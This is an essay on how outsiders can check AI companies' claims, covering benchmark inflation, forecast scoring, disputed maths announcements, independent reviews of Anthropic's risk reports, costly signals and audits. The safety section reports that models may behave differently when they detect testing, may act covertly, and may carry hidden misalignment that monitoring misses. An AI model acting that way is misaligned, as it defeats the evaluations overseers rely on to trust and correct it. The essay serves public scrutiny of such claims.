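By the early 1990s, researchers could add human genes to animals, and they hoped this would stop a patient's immune system from attacking an animal organ. One leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A regulator recalled that the official committee included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists because whole-organ transplants had seemed close, although animal cells might also have been useful in the brain. But once researchers got past the first immune reaction, they ran into others. About ten years later, many of the people who had shared these hopes thought them naive.

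The same people disagreed about whether stem cells, the newer promise, would also disappoint. A kidney surgeon thought they would not, because putting a pig kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do" and stem cells did not go against biology like that. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to hit the same obstacles and blamed the hype on people's need to raise money.

Brown and Michael explain the pattern with the "certainty trough", which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described in a 1990 study of nuclear missile guidance. It is a curve that plots people's uncertainty against their distance from the work. Researchers who produce the knowledge are cautious because they have seen how much can go wrong in the laboratory. Uncertainty is lowest among people who only use the results, and it rises again among outsiders who object to the technology or are committed to a rival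 one.

Scientists who promise breakthroughs in public have two roles. As researchers they doubt their results, but as entrepreneurs they use those results to attract investment and sound certain. Brown and Michael think people can switch between the roles without feeling any contradiction. They add that entrepreneurs benefit at once if a promise raises the share price, while a promise that fails years later usually harms investors, patients and public bodies.

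However, a technology that attracts high expectations can still succeed. In March 2024, surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient, and a formal trial began in 2025. The promise made in the 1990s was decades too early, but the surgeon who thought pig kidneys went against nature seems to have been too pessimistic.

### Whether AI fits the pattern

Some of the people closest to AI work are the most confident. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told Congress that public discussion often treats AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies treat it as "an entirely serious goal". Fisher and Severini, who quote this testimony, use the term "transformationalists" for people who expect AI to transform society, many of whom work in the industry.

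Users do not fit the trough either. In Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), the executives are confident, but some of the software engineers who might use the tools are sceptical. A kidney patient in 1995 could not try a pig kidney, but a programmer can find out in an afternoon that an AI model's code does not work. Many AI users can therefore gather evidence about today's models themselves, though not about future ones.

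The trough fits better when specialists examine detailed evidence on a narrow question. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to establish how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic's technical documents are similarly hedged. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) rates it as only "somewhat unlikely" that training the models it covers produced severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that the developers have not noticed. Anthropic's essays and its pitch to investors are much more confident about what AI will achieve, so one company can contain both the researcher and the entrepreneur.

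Insiders at AI companies may be confident because they have seen unreleased models, because people who believe in AGI are more likely to work there, or because they own shares. If unreleased models are the reason, insiders should forecast the next year or two better than outsiders do. If shares are the reason, their confidence should fade after they sell. Geoffrey Hinton's alarm did not fade when he left Google, but that is only one case.

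Insiders have less of an advantage in forecasting over longer periods, so an AI researcher's view of the next model deserves more weight than their view of the economy in 2040. Fisher and Severini argue that long-range forecasts about AI depend mostly on beliefs about history and technological change, which technical training does not supply. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

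### What outsiders can check

It is often more useful to ask how anyone could check a claim than to ask who made it.

| Claim | Best available check | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a computer-checked proof | Run the checking program | The company's account of how it found the proof |
| A benchmark score | Repeat the test on the released model | That the model had not seen the questions, and that the company reported all its attempts |
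| A dated forecast | Wait for the date | Very little, if the forecaster defined the terms |
| A figure about the company's own work | Audit its records | What the company chose to count |
| A claim that a model is safe enough | Let independent specialists inspect the model and the company | That the tests would have found the danger |

A company can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anyone can run the checker, so readers do not have to rely on the company's honesty or reputation. AI companies released several major results in this form in 2026. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this takes much less work than checking the proof by hand.

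Companies can influence benchmark results, even though the scores look fairly objective. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had also each received about a fifth of the data from users' votes, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%.

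Testing several versions privately and publishing only the highest score raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models get scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best is ordinary product development, but only if the company releases that one. Meta's experimental Llama 4 model ranked second, while the version it released to the public ranked around 32nd.

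The ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said every developer could submit private versions. Several members of the study team worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies the study criticised. Neither point explains the gap between Meta's two models.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, failed for a different reason. OpenAI introduced it in 2024 as a more reliable version of an older test, but said in February 2026 that it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflated their scores. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores. A score from the benchmark's last months could therefore be too high or too low. New or private questions reduce the first problem, but outsiders must then trust whoever keeps them.

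### Scoring dated promises

In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve, Fortune (2025) reported. The deadline for the 90% forecast was September 2025. The twelve-month forecast could hardly be wrong, because Amodei said only that it "may" happen.

The forecast apparently did not come true for the industry as a whole. When The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to judge it that month, Claude gave it an F. A chatbot's estimate is poor evidence, but Redwood Research looked more closely in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and concluded in autumn 2025 that the forecast had probably not come true, even when read charitably as a claim about Anthropic alone.

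Amodei's forecast looked better with time. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), which its writer had planned a year earlier expecting a laugh, judged that Amodei had not been exactly right but that his figure of 90% of lines might well be right by then. The post offered no measurement. Anthropic's own figure of more than 80%, for May 2026, is firmer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the share was in the low single digits in February 2025. Anthropic therefore came at least close to Amodei's figure, though some eight months late and only inside the company that builds the tool. Amodei was right about the direction and much closer on the size of the change than most sceptics expected.

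The share of code written by AI is also a weak measure of how much work AI does. Anthropic says its engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but The Decoder notes that the real gain in productivity is unclear. If people wrote exactly 20% of that code, each engineer would be writing 1.6 times their total 2024 daily output by hand. That is hard to believe when Anthropic describes an engineer who has not written a line in five months. Either Claude's share was above 87.5%, which "more than 80%" allows, or the company measured the share and the output differently.

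The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. It published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and later that year pushed its forecast for automated programming back by several years. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved sharply the other way. Every forecaster in the update now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the one who expected it soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

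A group that only wanted attention would have had little reason to postpone its own headline date, so the delay is some evidence of good faith. The dates have moved so much, though, that no single one deserves much weight. The exception for a deliberate slowdown could also cause a dispute later if a government or company slows down only a little.

Forecasts with probabilities are easier to score. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The authors put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If it happens, the most confident author scores 0.12 and the least confident 0.42. If it does not, the scores are reversed. Either could score better by luck, so only a long list of forecasts would show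 who is the better forecaster. Company executives rarely attach probabilities to their promises or publish such a list.

### Why belief spreads from one claim to another

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed the problems as "open" only because he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised. Bloom added that the model's ability to search the literature was already impressive and needed no exaggeration.

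Few people remembered the accurate part. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as a sign that the company's path to superintelligence was becoming less clear. But the episode revealed much more about how carefully OpenAI's staff checked a social media post than about what the company's next models could do.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that this number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, as it does when the points form a suitable grid. According to OpenAI (2026), the model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ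 can be 0.014, which is small but still makes the number of pairs grow faster than Erdős's conjecture allows.

This time outside mathematicians checked the proof before the announcement and wrote a companion paper. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* notes that Bloom was among them. A reader who had concluded in October that such models could only repeat published answers was proved wrong within seven months.

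The proof is correct, but it does not establish everything in the announcement. OpenAI described the result as autonomous and said that it came from a general model with no special training for mathematics. It published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning and a proof that mathematicians had rewritten, but not the original output. Smithsonian magazine quotes the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame complaining that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its prompts, training data or computing resources. Readers also cannot judge how reliable the model is, because they cannot tell how many other Erdős problems it failed to solve.

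OpenAI then suggested that a model with these abilities would also be useful in biology, medicine and engineering, and that the abilities were part of its path towards automated research. This is plausible, since following a long argument is useful in every science. But OpenAI also explains that mathematics is a clear test of reasoning because its problems are precise and people can check the proofs. Medicine is harder to check, because a drug can fail in patients even when every step of the reasoning behind it looked sound.

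People extend belief in this way because they cannot check each claim and judge the speaker instead. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that a company checks its announcements carefully, and that careful companies' announcements are true 95% of the time and careless ones' 50% of the time. The listener should then give a new announcement an 86% chance of being true. If it proves true, the chance for the next one rises to about 90%. If it proves false, the chance falls to 63%, and one later true announcement is not enough to bring it back to 86%.

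This reasoning works only if the same habits produced both claims. If a company misdescribes one mathematical result, that gives people a reason to doubt its next announcement about mathematics, but much less reason to doubt its revenue figures, which accountants check, or a proof that a computer has verified.

### Why safety claims are the hardest to check

A company can show that a model is dangerous with one example, but no number of harmless examples shows that it is safe. The model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that the company's models are better at acting covertly than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is weak evidence about whether Claude is hiding something.

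A company can also be sincere but mistaken. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for readers in cybersecurity, reports that Anthropic discovered a gap in one of its automated filters that had been there for eleven months. Anthropic therefore had to revise its earlier judgement of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

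METR reviewed the misalignment rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

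The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself, because that reason will stop applying. If models are safe mostly because they can't do much harm, each more capable model weakens the case that they are safe. Their abilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to the August commentary, models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, so these tests can no longer measure further progress.

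METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk claims several times, each time agreeing that the risk was low but with reservations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, found weaknesses in several of the claims supporting Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence for a low risk from automated research inadequate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised that threshold since its previous report, which makes the reports harder to compare.

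One explanation is that Anthropic reaches the right conclusions by poor arguments. Another is that evaluators find it easier to criticise an argument than to contradict the company's overall conclusion. These reviews are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, but a review that rejected a company's rating would be.

### How much access, and how independent

The October review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the arrangement that let METR see far more for the November assessment. But Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.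 METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Deeper access makes METR's conclusions better informed but harder for anyone else to check. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is independent.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties have not silenced it, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement after a review it disliked.

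An evaluator that works with several companies depends less on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside AI companies, included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. People would notice if a company refused to take part in a later round.

### What a costly action proves

Outsiders who cannot inspect a company can still look at what it gives up to back its claims. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true. Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that an action can be more informative if it would be too difficult or expensive for someone who lacked the quality it is meant to show. A guarantee works this way, since a manufacturer of bad washing machines would lose money by promising to repair them for ten years.

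Large compute contracts are expensive, so signing one usually shows that managers believe they will need the capacity. This evidence is limited, because others may bear part of the loss, some contracts allow an early exit, and managers who doubt their company's promises may still sign to keep up with a rival. Managers may also sincerely believe something false. Investors in the British railway mania, for example, risked their own money on forecasts that could not all be right.

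People also disagree about what to infer from a company's costly actions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about whether Anthropic takes safety as seriously as it claims. Calvin cited the company's $500 billion in compute deals, its heavy spending on automating AI research and its retreat from unilateral safety commitments. He also cited a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later withdrew in part, that blamed hacking incidents involving Claude on a faulty setup. Amodei replied with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model, support for a California safety law and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

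Amodei's examples vary in strength. Strict biological filters annoy paying customers and bring little obvious commercial benefit, so they are good evidence of concern about safety. Amodei also listed support for limits on chip exports, but those limits slow Chinese rivals, so a company with no interest in safety might support them too. Mowshowitz accepts that the measures came at substantial cost but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

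### Securities law and outside audit

American regulators have punished companies for "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000. Delphia had claimed to use AI to analyse its clients' data when it did not. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system, which still needed human help with most orders. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. According to the charges, Nate raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers abroad were completing most of them by hand.

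The claims in these cases were about what a product did at the time, so an investigator could compare them with the company's records and find them false. The law is much less useful against broad forecasts, such as those in executives' essays. The companies were also small, perhaps because small firms are more likely to invent a capability they lack. A frontier company is more likely to exaggerate a capability it has, which regulators find harder to prove.

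Audits could cover claims that securities law does not. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due to be in place.

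The auditors will therefore start before they know what standards to apply. A financial auditor of a listed American company works from detailed accounting rules, must meet legal tests of independence and answers to a public oversight board. The accord's auditors may get similar backing, but a voluntary commitment doesn't guarantee it. A company that can choose its auditor, set the audit's scope and keep the findings private could satisfy the agreement without telling outsiders much.

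Even a strict audit would cover only some claims. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it described, gave its safety team the promised compute and reported every serious incident, but cannot confirm a forecast that AI will do most office work by 2030. The auditor could, however, compare the forecasts the company gives its board with those it gives the public.
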